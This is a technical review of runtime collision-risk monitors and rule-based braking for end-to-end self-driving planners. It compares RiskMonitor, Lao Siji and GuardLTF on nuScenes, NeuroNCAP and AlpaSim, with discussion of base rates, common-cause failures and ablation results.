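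### RiskMonitor-T, RiskMonitor-G and a plain overlap check

Xiong and colleagues built two versions of RiskMonitor. One of them, RiskMonitor-T, takes only the planner's tokens as input. These are lists of a few hundred numbers that the planner computes just before its final outputs. One token represents the plan, and each of the others represents a road user. An attention layer weights the road users' tokens by their relevance to the plan, and a small network turns the result into a collision probability.

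RiskMonitor-G also uses the geometry of the predicted traffic relative to the plan. The planner already turns each road user's token into a box and six possible trajectories. RiskMonitor-G uses these to calculate 119 numbers per road user, mostly the offsets between its predicted positions and the car's planned positions at six moments from 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to the overall estimate, because hitting any one of them is a collision.

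A simpler monitor would check only whether the planned path overlaps the predicted trajectories. Xiong and colleagues tested this by applying the rule behind the label to each road user's most likely predicted trajectory. When this check finds an overlap, it is usually right. But it gives every plan without a predicted overlap a score of zero, including 39% to 55% of all dangerous plans, depending on the planner. A plan that barely clears a predicted car gets the same score as a plan for an empty road, so the check can catch more dangerous plans only by flagging zero-scored plans at random.

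### Results on recorded drives

The open-loop test uses nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives, and four planners: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. Xiong and colleagues trained the monitors on 700 scenes and tested them on 150 others, which total about 50 minutes of driving. The table gives precision in percent at two thresholds, one that catches half of the dangerous plans and a lower one that catches 70%.

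| Planner | Overlap check, 50% recall | RiskMonitor-T, 50% | RiskMonitor-G, 50% | Overlap check, 70% recall | RiskMonitor-T, 70% | RiskMonitor-G, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 57.9 | 33.5 | 63.1 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 37.2 |
| VAD | 27.7 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 11.1 | 22.7 | 37.4 |
| GenAD | 66.0 | 41.7 | 59.3 | 14.7 | 31.3 | 42.8 |
| SparseDrive | 72.8 | 43.3 | 54.3 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 36.8 |

At 50% recall, the overlap check has higher precision on GenAD and SparseDrive, though neither difference is statistically significant. At 70% recall, it has no more overlaps to flag on any of the four planners, and its precision drops sharply. The confidence intervals are wide. For example, the interval for RiskMonitor-G's 63.1% on UniAD runs from 40.8% to 87.9%.

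AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once, separates the monitors more clearly. It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous plan higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the four planners, RiskMonitor-G has an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 for RiskMonitor-T and 0.72 to 0.79 for the overlap check.

Most of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over RiskMonitor-T comes from the offsets. Adding the exact overlap as another input made no difference, presumably because the network can compute it from the offsets.

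Passengers would notice episodes of braking rather than single flagged plans, so Xiong and colleagues also counted runs of consecutive alarms. RiskMonitor-G caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes with one false episode every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The researchers write that a rate fit for real use, such as one false alarm an hour, can't be measured on 50 minutes of driving.

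### NeuroNCAP

The team ran the closed-loop test in *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that uses 14 nuScenes scenes and a neural renderer trained to produce camera images from new positions. In each scenario, one vehicle is on a collision course with the tested car, and they collide after about four seconds if neither changes speed or direction. The vehicle stands in the car's lane in stationary scenarios, crosses from one side in side scenarios, and comes towards the car in the car's lane in frontal scenarios.

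UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs and VAD in 92.5% when the car followed their raw plans. UniAD normally adds a correction step that pushes planned positions away from predicted traffic, which lowered its crash rate to 68.7%. But the step moves each position separately, and it sometimes made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

Ljungbergh and colleagues also tried a simple brake that used UniAD's own detections. It braked for anything less than 2 seconds away in a straight corridor ahead, extending 2 m to either side of the car's center line. The car crashed in only 9.6% of stationary runs, so the detections were good enough to avoid most of those crashes. It crashed in every frontal and side run, though at lower speed. A corridor brake reacts to where a vehicle is now, which is too late when the vehicle approaches from the side or head-on at speed.

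### Stopping the car when the risk is high

Xiong and colleagues attached each monitor to UniAD with its correction step switched on. Once a plan's risk reaches the threshold, the car brakes to a standstill and stays there until the run ends. The deceleration in m/s² is 1.5 times the speed in m/s, capped at 6 m/s². With no braking delay in the simulation, the car needs about 9.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed, a stationary obstacle is about 40 m away when the scenario begins, so the car can still stop in time if the alarm comes nearly three seconds later.

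They tested each monitor only on scenes it had not trained on, with 50 runs for each of 20 combinations of scene and scenario type. The table shows the collision rates in percent. The figures for the corridor brake come from Ljungbergh and colleagues.

| Scenario | Corridor brake | UniAD, no monitor | With overlap check | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 9.6 | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
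| Frontal | 100.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Side | 100.0 | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Mean of the three | 69.9 | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

Braking clearly helps here, but most of the gain does not require a learned monitor. The overlap check alone removes 30.6 of the 40.2 percentage points that RiskMonitor-G removes. Nearly all of the remaining 9.6 points come from the frontal scenarios, where RiskMonitor-T does even better than RiskMonitor-G.

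The avoided frontal collisions are odd, because Ljungbergh and colleagues designed those scenarios so that braking could only soften the crash. The other vehicle follows a fixed trajectory, aimed at where the tested car would be if it kept going. A car that stops early may end up just beside that trajectory, so the other vehicle passes it. If so, some of these collisions were avoided by luck, because of where the car happened to stop.

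The differences between the monitors are also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the braking results, and the frontal figures rest on five scenes, each accounting for 20 percentage points. The 12-point gap between the two versions of RiskMonitor could come from a single scene. They ran the closed-loop test only with UniAD, so we can't tell from these results whether the other three planners would benefit as much.

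Collision rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. For the unmodified SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports 52.7%, while *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.0%. RiskMonitor's 23.7% is therefore useful mainly in comparison with the 63.9% from the same team.

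### A benchmark that favours stopping

NeuroNCAP makes stopping look better than it would be on a road, because Ljungbergh and colleagues removed all other moving vehicles from the scenes, so nothing can hit the stopped car from behind. In AlpaSim, the vehicles behind replay recorded motion and probably hit a stopped car more often than real traffic would.

Seyam and colleagues found direct evidence that stopping works well there. They retrained a planner called DiffusionDrive on simulated dangers in two ways. Teaching it to follow a carefully computed escape lowered its collision rate from 37.5% to 30.8%, while teaching it to brake as hard as possible every time lowered the rate to 33.1%. They attribute the small difference to the set-up, which had one other vehicle and no cross traffic, so stopping usually worked.

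The published comparison lacks a useful control, a car that brakes at the start of every run regardless of risk. If that car crashed about as rarely as the one with RiskMonitor-G, the monitor's risk estimates would have contributed little to the result.

Better training might also prevent some of these crashes without a brake. Seyam and colleagues cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2% by retraining each planner on 50 generated scenes aimed at its weaknesses. UniAD seems harder to improve this way. In *CriticalScenes*, retraining it on dangerous scenes lowered its collision rate only from 66.7% to 65.2%. A brake could still help after retraining, since the retrained SparseDrive crashed in about one run out of eight.

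### The base-rate problem

On NeuroNCAP, RiskMonitor-G has a precision of 95.0% at 50% recall. This isn't enough to show that it is close to usable, because precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of samples that are dangerous. Xiong and colleagues deliberately balanced the data, so the base rate there is 50.4%.

Of 10,000 such samples, 5,040 are dangerous, and the monitor flags half of them, or 2,520. If 95.0% of its alarms are correct, it also flags about 132 of the 4,960 harmless samples. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless samples that it flags, is therefore about 2.7%.

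Now suppose that only 1% of the samples are dangerous and the monitor is exactly as good as before. It flags 50 of the 100 dangerous samples and 2.7% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is about 264. Only 16% of its alarms are correct. In general,

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of dangerous samples. With *r* at 50% and *f* at 2.7%:

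| Share of dangerous samples | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50.4% (NeuroNCAP) | 95% | 0.05 |
| 8.1% (UniAD on nuScenes) | 62% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 16% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 53 |
| 0.03% | 0.6% | 180 |

The calculation predicts a precision of 62% for UniAD on nuScenes (second row), close to the measured 63.1%. The monitor is about equally good at telling dangerous from harmless plans in both tests, and the drop in precision from 95% to 63% is almost entirely due to the base rate.

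The last row uses a figure that Seyam and colleagues cite, that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of real driving time. It isn't a forecast for RiskMonitor, because that figure is based on a different definition of danger from RiskMonitor's label. The false-alarm rate could be lower on an empty motorway than in the city traffic of nuScenes, but for half of the alarms to be correct when 0.1% of samples are dangerous, the monitor could flag only 0.05% of the harmless ones, about a fiftieth of its present rate.

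The thresholds that triggered the brake were looser than in this calculation. Xiong and colleagues chose each one to maximise the true-alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate, which does not account for how rare danger is. On the data used to set the thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged 6% to 20% of the harmless samples. If 1% of samples were dangerous, only 3% to 14% of such alarms would be correct. The thresholds also ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on which scenes the team used to set them, so a value that works on some streets may be wrong on others.

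The monitor can also cause needless stops because it was trained to assess UniAD's uncorrected plans, while the car follows the plans produced by the correction step. It can therefore trigger the brake for a danger that the correction has already removed.

NeuroNCAP can't measure how many needless stops the brake would cause, because every scenario in it is dangerous. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and call the brake a proof of concept. They suggest braking more gently when the monitor is less certain, which would make false alarms less disruptive but no less frequent. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tests monitors for camera-guided aircraft landing, also finds that false alarms often offset large gains in safety.

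### Objects that the planner misses

The main objection to reading risk from the planner itself is common-cause failure. In one of the failed runs that Xiong and colleagues show, UniAD does not detect a bus directly ahead, RiskMonitor-T rates the plan as safe, and the car crashes.

The paper argues for reading the planner's features because the final outputs leave out information. A predicted trajectory is only a few points, while the token it comes from can also hold information about how the road user relates to the plan. The paper also argues that a missed object may still be represented in the features, citing earlier evidence that UniAD's planning responds to vehicles its tracker has lost. A small network that reads features the planner already computes takes little extra compute and doesn't require retraining the planner.

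They tested the objection by splitting the dangerous plans on nuScenes according to whether the planner had detected the object involved. Each planner had missed the object in between 10.6% and 20.7% of its dangerous plans. The table shows the percentage of dangerous plans that each monitor caught when its threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless plans.

| Planner | RiskMonitor-T, object detected | RiskMonitor-T, object missed | RiskMonitor-G, object detected | RiskMonitor-G, object missed |
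|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 56.9 | 12.5 | 78.8 | 17.5 |
| VAD | 56.7 | 42.7 | 69.8 | 75.0 |
| GenAD | 65.8 | 48.3 | 77.0 | 63.8 |
| SparseDrive | 64.5 | 51.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The objection holds for UniAD, where both monitors catch few of the dangers the planner missed. On VAD and SparseDrive, RiskMonitor-G does about as well with missed objects as with detected ones. The difference probably arises because UniAD passes on only the road users it is tracking. From the other three planners, RiskMonitor-G gets the 100 most likely candidates, which can include some too weak to count as detections. That helps with a half-hidden cyclist, but not with an object that leaves no trace in the features, for example because glare has washed out the image.

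UniAD may do worse than the table suggests. When it tracks no vehicle, RiskMonitor has nothing to score, so Xiong and colleagues had to exclude 1,369 of the 6,019 nuScenes test samples. In the braking test, these cases raise no alarm, so neither the planner nor the monitor would respond to an undetected car on an otherwise empty road.

NeuroNCAP seldom tests this weakness. Seyam and colleagues checked every DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive crash on it and found that the planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of cases. Ljungbergh and colleagues report that UniAD detected the other vehicle in 83% to 98% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 m. These planners mostly crash into things they have detected, which is the kind of failure RiskMonitor is best placed to catch. The fall from 63.9% to 23.7% is therefore evidence of how RiskMonitor handles planning errors, but very little evidence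 of how it handles missed objects.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes among the ways a monitor design can fail, including sensors that find the same situations difficult. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor before engineers may treat the learned component as not safety-related. RiskMonitor shares its cameras and most of its processing with the planner, so it seems unlikely to meet that requirement alone. It could still be useful alongside a brake with its own sensors.

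The balance can also shift as planners improve. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) simulated a learned driving controller with a separate safety monitor and found that training the controller further could make the monitor less effective. In some cases the controller became safer while the vehicle as a whole became less safe. Something similar could happen with RiskMonitor. If retraining teaches a planner to react to the vehicles it detects, a larger share of the remaining crashes will involve vehicles it misses, and RiskMonitor is weakest on those, at least with UniAD.

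### Separating the two effects

Reading the planner's features may add information that its outputs lack, but it may also carry over the planner's blind spots. The existing comparisons don't separate these effects. Every learned version that Xiong and colleagues tested reads the tokens. The overlap check doesn't, but it is also a fixed rule, so RiskMonitor-G might beat it because of the tokens or just because a trained network uses the geometry better.

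Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test for the first effect. The test adds the planner's internal features to a good monitor that uses only the planner's outputs and the car's own motion, and measures whether the monitor improves on the same samples. On VAD, the monitor did not improve. Using the car's motion, the route command and the planned trajectory, it predicted large departures from the human driver's path with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for a monitor using only the planning features and 0.917 for the combination.

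That comparison slightly favors the output-based monitor over the features, because the departure is calculated from the same trajectory that the monitor receives. But the two also scored about the same, 0.703 and 0.705, when predicting whether the plan would pass within 1 m of a road user, which is close to RiskMonitor's own label. RiskMonitor-T reached 0.85 on the same planner and dataset. The two teams sampled and labeled their data differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

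Evidence from another simulator is mixed. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a monitor that reads the features of three planners and predicts collisions, red-light violations and similar failures two seconds ahead. With at most 5% of harmless moments flagged, it caught 30% to 56% of the moments before a failure, while a simple monitor that checks for abrupt changes in recent plans and controls caught 15% to 28%. But when Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, as a real car would require, the simple monitor warned of 60% of the failures on one planner, while theirs warned of 44%.

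Separating the benefit of RiskMonitor's access to the planner's tokens from the harm of sharing its perception would require training three versions of the same network on the same samples. Each would get different inputs: only the planner's decoded boxes, trajectories and plan; those outputs plus the tokens; or the plan plus the output of a separate detector with its own sensor. The versions would be compared at the same false-alarm rate, with results split by whether the planner had detected the object. For detected objects, the gain from adding the tokens would show what the features contribute. For missed objects, the gap between the second and third versions would show how much performance is lost by sharing the planner's perception. NeuroNCAP has too few missed objects for this test, which would need scenes with obstacles that planners tend not to detect and enough ordinary driving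 to count needless stops.

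## Lao Siji: a rule-based speed limit behind an openpilot-derived policy

Lao Siji, which Gao and colleagues entered in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, uses a fixed rule to set the car's speed ten times a second, partly from the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. It has no separate emergency brake. When the team removed the part of the rule that uses this estimate, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 simulated scenes. The rule runs all the time, so the 61 extra collisions reflect the loss of ordinary car following as well as any emergency braking.

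### openpilot

The team started from openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by comma.ai. Owners fit a small camera device to their existing car, and the software steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own electronic controls. comma.ai's *Supported Cars* page lists 332 entries. openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it handles steering and speed together while a human driver supervises. On its *Safety* page, comma.ai sets two main requirements: the driver must be able to take over immediately, and the system must not change the car's course too quickly for the driver to react.

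A neural network plans openpilot's path. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, the default mode still controls speed with a conventional rule for following the car ahead, while an optional "Experimental" mode lets the network control speed too. comma.ai plans to make learned speed control part of the default mode in version 1.0. Lao Siji keeps the older approach, in which a learned policy plans the path and a rule sets the speed.

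The unmodified network keeps its lane and follows traffic, but it takes no route as input and can't turn at junctions. Gao and colleagues added a small network that feeds in the route and the car's recent motion. They kept the image-processing part fixed and trained about 5% of the parameters. The score on the 433 scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907, and a version of the system ranked third on the challenge's private scenes. This ranking may not have been final, because NVIDIA planned extra runs for at least the top three teams.

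### Training the path only

The team left speed out of the closed-loop training because openpilot's speed control already works in real cars and most of the early failures were lateral.

In each training round, the policy drove through the simulated scenes and the team collected the positions it reached. For most of these positions, a program with access to the map computed a path that returned the car to its proper place in the lane over the next 2 to 3 seconds, and the network learned to imitate that path. The corrected path kept the spacing between the planned positions, or widened it if the car was driving too slowly with nothing in its way. It never shortened the spacing, so no correction lowered the planned speed.

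A second training signal penalised plans that brought the car's outline within 0.3 m of a road edge or another road user in its path. Only the sideways part of this penalty reached the network, so a plan that ran into the back of a parked lorry could be corrected to the left or right, but not to stop short of the lorry. This prevented the network from reducing the penalty by standing still, which was a risk because the original model's plans already tended to slow towards a stop in closed loop.

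The speed rule depends on a good estimate of the lead vehicle, so the team also trained the modified network to keep reproducing the original model's other outputs, including that estimate.

### How the serving layer sets the speed

The software between the network and the simulator's controller, which the team calls the serving layer, keeps the planned path but works out its own target speed:

*v*\* = min(*v*_set, *v*_curve, *v*_lead)

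The lead limit, *v*_lead, comes from openpilot's existing car-following controller, which uses the network's estimate of the lead vehicle. The curve limit is √(*a*_lat/*κ*), where *a*_lat is the permitted sideways acceleration and *κ* is the curvature of the path ahead (one divided by the bend's radius). With a permitted value of 2 m/s², a bend with a 50 m radius would limit the car to 10 m/s. If the lead limit were 6 m/s, the target would then drop to 6 m/s. The car approaches the target gradually, with limits on how hard it brakes and how abruptly the braking changes.

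The set speed, *v*_set, is the higher of two values: the car's speed when the policy took control at the start of the scene, and the speed the network plans for 2 to 4 seconds ahead. The network can therefore raise the set speed but can't lower it below the starting speed. If the car enters a scene at 12 m/s and the network plans to stop for a crossing van, the set speed stays at 12 m/s. The car slows only if there is a bend or the lead estimate includes the van.

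### A continuous limit instead of a last-resort brake

The lead limit is a weak intervention, like GatedVLA's brake, but it has no trigger threshold. It applies whenever there is a vehicle to follow, even in ordinary traffic when no collision is imminent.

A car that starts braking earlier can brake more gently. Suppose the car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 60 m ahead. To match the other vehicle's speed with 20 m to spare, it must decelerate at 10²/(2 × 40), or 1.25 m/s². The brake in GatedVLA would not engage until the gap had shrunk to 23 m, and would then command about 3.6 m/s².

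If the network detects a vehicle that isn't there, an early, gradual speed limit may slow the car only mildly, whereas an emergency brake would jolt the passengers. But the limit is always active, so it is hard to evaluate by counting false and missed activations. Researchers would need to measure how much time and comfort passengers lose to unnecessary slowing, which AlpaSim's score hardly reflects.

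### Removing the lead limit

The table shows why scenes scored zero for Lao Siji, with and without the lead limit, and for three comparison systems. Offline training here means training only on recorded human drives, before any training in the simulator. py123d_garage is a planner that the challenge organisers trained in AlpaSim. It has no lead estimate, so it has no lead limit.

| System | Lateral failures | At-fault front collisions | Other | All zero-score scenes | Score |
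|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified openpilot network | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 | 0.38 |
| After offline training | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 | 0.77 |
| Lao Siji | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 | 0.91 |
| Lao Siji without the lead limit | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 | 0.76 |
| py123d_garage | 29 | 31 | 3 | 63 | 0.77 |

Without the lead limit, Lao Siji's score fell by 0.150 (95% confidence interval 0.116 to 0.185). Front collisions accounted for 61 of the 68 additional failures, and lateral failures barely changed. In this test, the team also removed two small challenge-specific rules, but those made no measurable difference on their own.

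This is strong evidence that Lao Siji's car following depends on the rule and on the lead estimate that feeds it. The size of the effect needs careful interpretation, because the set speed can't fall below the starting speed. In a scene that begins at speed, removing the lead limit takes away the car's only way of slowing for traffic, so the test compares a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead with one that mostly can't.

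A fairer alternative is to let the car follow the speeds in the network's own plan. This lowered the score by 0.116, only slightly less than removing the lead limit did. The policy had been trained in the simulator with the rule on, so either change also made it drive at speeds it had not been trained for, which could explain part of the drop in score.

The lead limit also accounts for Lao Siji's advantage over py123d_garage in AlpaSim, since the two systems score about the same without it. On HUGSIM, another simulator built from recorded drives, they scored about the same even with the limit, at 0.460 for Lao Siji and 0.457 for py123d_garage. Lao Siji scored slightly lower there on avoiding collisions, at 0.771 against 0.793. The limit's large benefit in AlpaSim may therefore depend partly on that simulator's scenes and scoring.

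### Training did not reduce front collisions

Gao and colleagues added and removed training rounds and several kinds of training data. Front collisions stayed between 12 and 18 scenes throughout, while lateral failures fell from 56 after offline training to 16 in the final system.

That range leaves out the unmodified openpilot network, which had 38 front collisions with the same serving layer. Offline training reduced them to 15. The unmodified network had no proper route input, so it may have hit things that a car following the route would never have encountered. The team did not investigate the cause, but the drop shows that better path planning can prevent some front collisions even when a rule controls the speed.

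The constant count may also hide a small improvement, because a car that stays on the road longer has more opportunities to hit something. In *OPTED* (2026), Da Col, Igl and colleagues describe a similar effect. After they trained a policy called LTFv6 in AlpaSim, at-fault collisions appeared to rise, but the car was also driving further, and the distance between collisions stayed about the same.

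### Whether a policy can learn to brake

The recipe gave the network no target for slowing down, so these results don't show that a network can't learn to brake. Gao and colleagues state that they did not test this.

They came closest in some earlier variants that used the human driver's pace as the speed target. The score did not change measurably, and each variant had more scenes in which the car had an at-fault collision or left the road. But the human's pace is a poor guide to how hard the car should brake once the car is in a different position at a different time than the human was.

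Other systems offer limited evidence that a driving policy can learn to brake. Without any lead limit, py123d_garage had 31 front collisions and Lao Siji had 76, so py123d_garage's network has probably learned some braking. It still had twice as many front collisions as Lao Siji with the limit.

The training method in *OPTED* covers speed as well as path. A teacher policy learns to drive by trial and error in a simple simulator that supplies exact positions instead of images. It then shows a camera-based policy what it would have done from each position that policy reaches. The score of one camera-based policy, LTFv6, rose from 26.5% to 41.8%, mostly because departures from the road nearly halved. In one example, a second policy, VaVAM, learned to stop at a red light where it had previously left its lane and hit an oncoming vehicle. LTFv6 still drove the same distance between collisions,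 which is discouraging, but Da Col and colleagues trained only the last part of each network, for just two passes through the scenes.

comma.ai has also changed how it trains speed control. In its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the company explains that its earlier simulator could change the car's speed only slightly, which made it hard to show the network how to slow to a suitable speed. The newer network trains on video generated by another neural network, which removes this restriction. Users of the development version now prefer the learned speed control to openpilot's rule-based cruise control. Their preference is a sign of smoother or more sensible driving, but it doesn't measure emergency braking, and the release keeps a fallback based on the estimated lead car.

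### When a plan asks for impossible braking

The serving layer also protects the car from a fault in how the simulator carries out plans. AlpaSim's controller steers and brakes to reach the planned positions on time, with no penalty on steering. If the positions are too close together for the car's speed, it can't brake hard enough and overshoots them. The controller then uses the steering as well, and the car can spin.

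When the team passed Lao Siji's raw plans straight to the controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. It spun in 4 when the serving layer followed the network's planned speeds, and in none with the full layer. Using the raw plans lowered the score by 0.122, about as much as following the planned speeds did, so preventing spins accounts for only part of the layer's benefit.

Da Col and colleagues independently found the same problem with VaVAM, which doesn't receive the car's current speed. Fewer than 1% of the scenes in its training data exceeded 50 km/h, compared with 22% in AlpaSim. At motorway speed, it planned to go much slower than the car was moving. This required impossible braking, which the controller turned into swerving.

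They fixed much of this with a friction circle, a limit on braking and cornering combined:

√(*a*_brake² + *a*_side²) ≤ *a*_max

Tyres have limited grip, so hard braking leaves less for cornering. If *a*_max is 8 m/s², a car braking at 6 m/s² can corner at no more than about 5.3 m/s². With this limit, VaVAM's score after training rose from 37.1% to 50.6%. The limit had almost no effect on a policy that did receive the current speed, which suggests that the fault starts in the plan.

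The same fault could affect an emergency brake that works by moving the planned positions closer together. Such a brake has to request a slowdown that the car can achieve, as GatedVLA's does.

### Collisions at turns and stop lines

Over three training runs, the final version of Lao Siji had 44 at-fault front collisions. Of these, 10 happened in left turns, 9 of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. Another 12 happened at stops or when setting off from a stop line, 8 of them with crossing traffic. Another 12 happened in right turns, 7 of them with standing vehicles.

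A rule for following the vehicle ahead is poorly suited to most of these situations. A crossing car isn't a lead vehicle until it enters the planned path, and by then the gap may be very short. In a tight turn, a stationary vehicle may come into view late. On its *Limitations* page for openpilot, comma.ai warns about the same difficulties with stationary vehicles in the lane, cross traffic, oncoming vehicles and vehicles on curves.

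Lao Siji also tended to arrive too early. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of the 44 collisions, and in 31 of those the car was ahead of where the human had been, by a median of 2 seconds, or 20 m at 10 m/s. The human may have waited for a gap when Lao Siji did not. Training only ever sped up the car's plans, and the serving layer kept the network from lowering the set speed below its starting value. Gao and colleagues suspect that both contributed, but they did not test either separately.

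Some of these collisions may be caused by replay, since a recorded driver crossing the junction can't brake for a car that arrives early. An emergency brake as a backup to the lead limit might prevent others, especially those with stationary vehicles, if it checked along the curved path. It would probably help less with crossing traffic, which GatedVLA's brake also sometimes missed. The team lists yielding to crossing traffic and emergency braking as skills that future training might add.

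### openpilot and the factory emergency brake

openpilot normally works alongside the carmaker's automatic emergency braking. According to openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features*, the software replaces the factory lane-keeping system on every supported car and the factory cruise control on some. It should preserve the other factory functions, including automatic emergency braking. comma.ai's FAQ, *What is openpilot?*, describes the same arrangement. On cars where openpilot replaces the cruise control, its own collision warning supplements the factory warning.

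The factory brake matters because comma.ai deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. The *Limitations* page warns that the car may not stop in time if a vehicle ahead stops quickly. For example, a system with a 3.5 m/s² braking limit and the 0.4 s delay used earlier would need 65 m to stop from 20 m/s, about twice the distance needed with full braking.

If openpilot's speed control fails on the road, the driver or the car's factory emergency braking system can still brake. Lao Siji had neither backup in AlpaSim, so its 15 front collisions don't predict how often openpilot would crash on the road. But on some cars openpilot also uses radar, and if the factory system depends on the same sensor, dirt or damage could affect both.

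Some experimental openpilot configurations disable the car's factory emergency braking. *Supported Cars* marks 22 Honda and Acura entries on which enabling openpilot's alpha-stage speed control disables the whole factory collision-mitigation system, including emergency braking and forward collision warning. According to a similar note, the option disables all of EyeSight, Subaru's driver-assistance system, including its emergency braking. This is probably because the same factory unit runs both cruise control and emergency braking, so openpilot can't take over one without disabling the other.

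The option appears only in development versions of openpilot. An owner who turns it on loses the factory emergency braking and must rely on openpilot's limited braking and their own attention.

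## GuardLTF: braking rules for a planner that mostly fails by leaving the road

Braking rules had much less opportunity to help in GuardLTF, the system with which Shu and colleagues won the nuPlan track of the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, because its planner mostly failed by leaving the road. In 3,625 simulated scenes, the planner left the road 92 times and had 11 at-fault collisions. Four simple rules reduced the 103 incident scenes to 90, but the mean score fell because some cars stood still for too long. Retraining one small part of the network, which moves the planned path sideways by about a decimetre, brought a much larger improvement.

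### The frozen planner

The planner is the public version of Latent TransFuser (LTF). The original *TransFuser* (2022) combined camera images with lidar. LTF uses only cameras and replaces the lidar input with a fixed grid of learned numbers, as *ManeuverFlow* (2026) describes.

After the replayed opening of each scene, called the hand-over, LTF makes a new plan every half second from two front-camera frames, the car's speed and points along the route. It outputs a trajectory and a predicted top-down map of the road and vehicles around the car. TransFuser introduced this kind of map as an extra training task that helps the network learn the layout of a scene. Shu and colleagues use LTF's map as the main input to their braking rules and leave LTF's weights unchanged.

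The four basic rules are:

- **Hold:** if the car is standing at the end of the hand-over, it stays where it is.
- **Release:** the car may set off once LTF's own plan accelerates and the lead vehicle has moved away.
- **Lead stop:** if the time to collision with a lead vehicle is short, or the map shows a road user in the space the car is about to occupy, the software shortens the plan so that the car stops first.
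- **Road guard:** if the plan leaves the predicted road, the software substitutes the closest plan that stays on it.

Only the lead stop resembles an emergency brake. It checks each new plan, once every 0.5 s, so a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between checks. GatedVLA's brake checks five times as often.

### What each addition changed

The table shows the ablation on the 3,625 validation scenes. Each row below the basic rules keeps everything from the row above, except that the final decoder replaces the first one.

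| System | Incident scenes | Road exits | At-fault collisions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF alone | 103 | 92 | 11 | 0.936 |
| With the four basic rules | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0.924 |
| With a first retrained decoder | 57 | 50 | 7 | 0.933 |
| With better following and a braking cap | 58 | 51 | 7 | 0.934 |
| With creeping and quicker starts | 58 | 51 | 7 | 0.953 |
| With the final decoder (full GuardLTF) | 45 | 38 | 7 | 0.957 |

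A scene with an incident scores zero, so the basic rules added at most 0.004 to the mean score by preventing incidents in 13 scenes. The mean score still fell by 0.012, which means the rules lowered it by about 0.016 elsewhere, nearly all of it through reduced progress.

The full system scored 0.021 higher than LTF alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.028. It did better in 411 scenes and worse in 176.

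### Few collisions for a brake to prevent

A fall from 11 collisions to 10 is too small to tell whether the lead stop works. LTF had about two at-fault collisions per hour of simulated driving, while GatedVLA without its brake had about 40, but the planners, roads and speeds all differ. The distances Shu and colleagues report imply that the car covered only about 23 m per scene, an average of 16 km/h including time spent stopped. With full braking and a 0.4 s delay, a car can stop from 16 km/h in about 3 m.

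After the team reduced the road exits, half of the remaining collisions were front collisions in which the car drove past the point where the human had stopped behind a vehicle. In 5 of 12 such cases, the human was already braking during the hand-over. The team therefore added a braking cap, which limits how far the car may travel if the human brakes hard behind a slow lead vehicle during the hand-over.

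Across all 11,146 available scenes, the cap removed three at-fault collisions and lost the full score in one scene. That is a good trade, but the number of collisions on the validation set did not change. The cap also depends on detecting a human driver's braking, a hint that a self-driving car would not normally have. On the road, the policy itself would have been driving in the preceding seconds, and if it had failed to brake, the cap would have nothing to detect.

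### The cost of holding a car

In a 5-second scene, a short delay can lower the score substantially. Suppose the recorded driver sets off after 1 s and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², covering 12 m by the end. A car that sets off one second after the driver covers 6.75 m, or 56% of that distance, and scores 0.70. If it sets off two seconds after the driver, it covers 3 m and scores 0.31.

Shu and colleagues keep the car stopped because LTF is bad at judging when to go. It waits reliably behind a stopped vehicle that it can see, but with no vehicle in front it tends to leave too early. In a set of scenes from Las Vegas, LTF's plan accelerated before the human did in 180 of 201 starts from rest. There is no simple rule in the recordings that could replace LTF's judgement, since even with no red light on the route and no vehicle within 15 m, the human drivers stayed stopped for the next 5.5 s about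 half the time.

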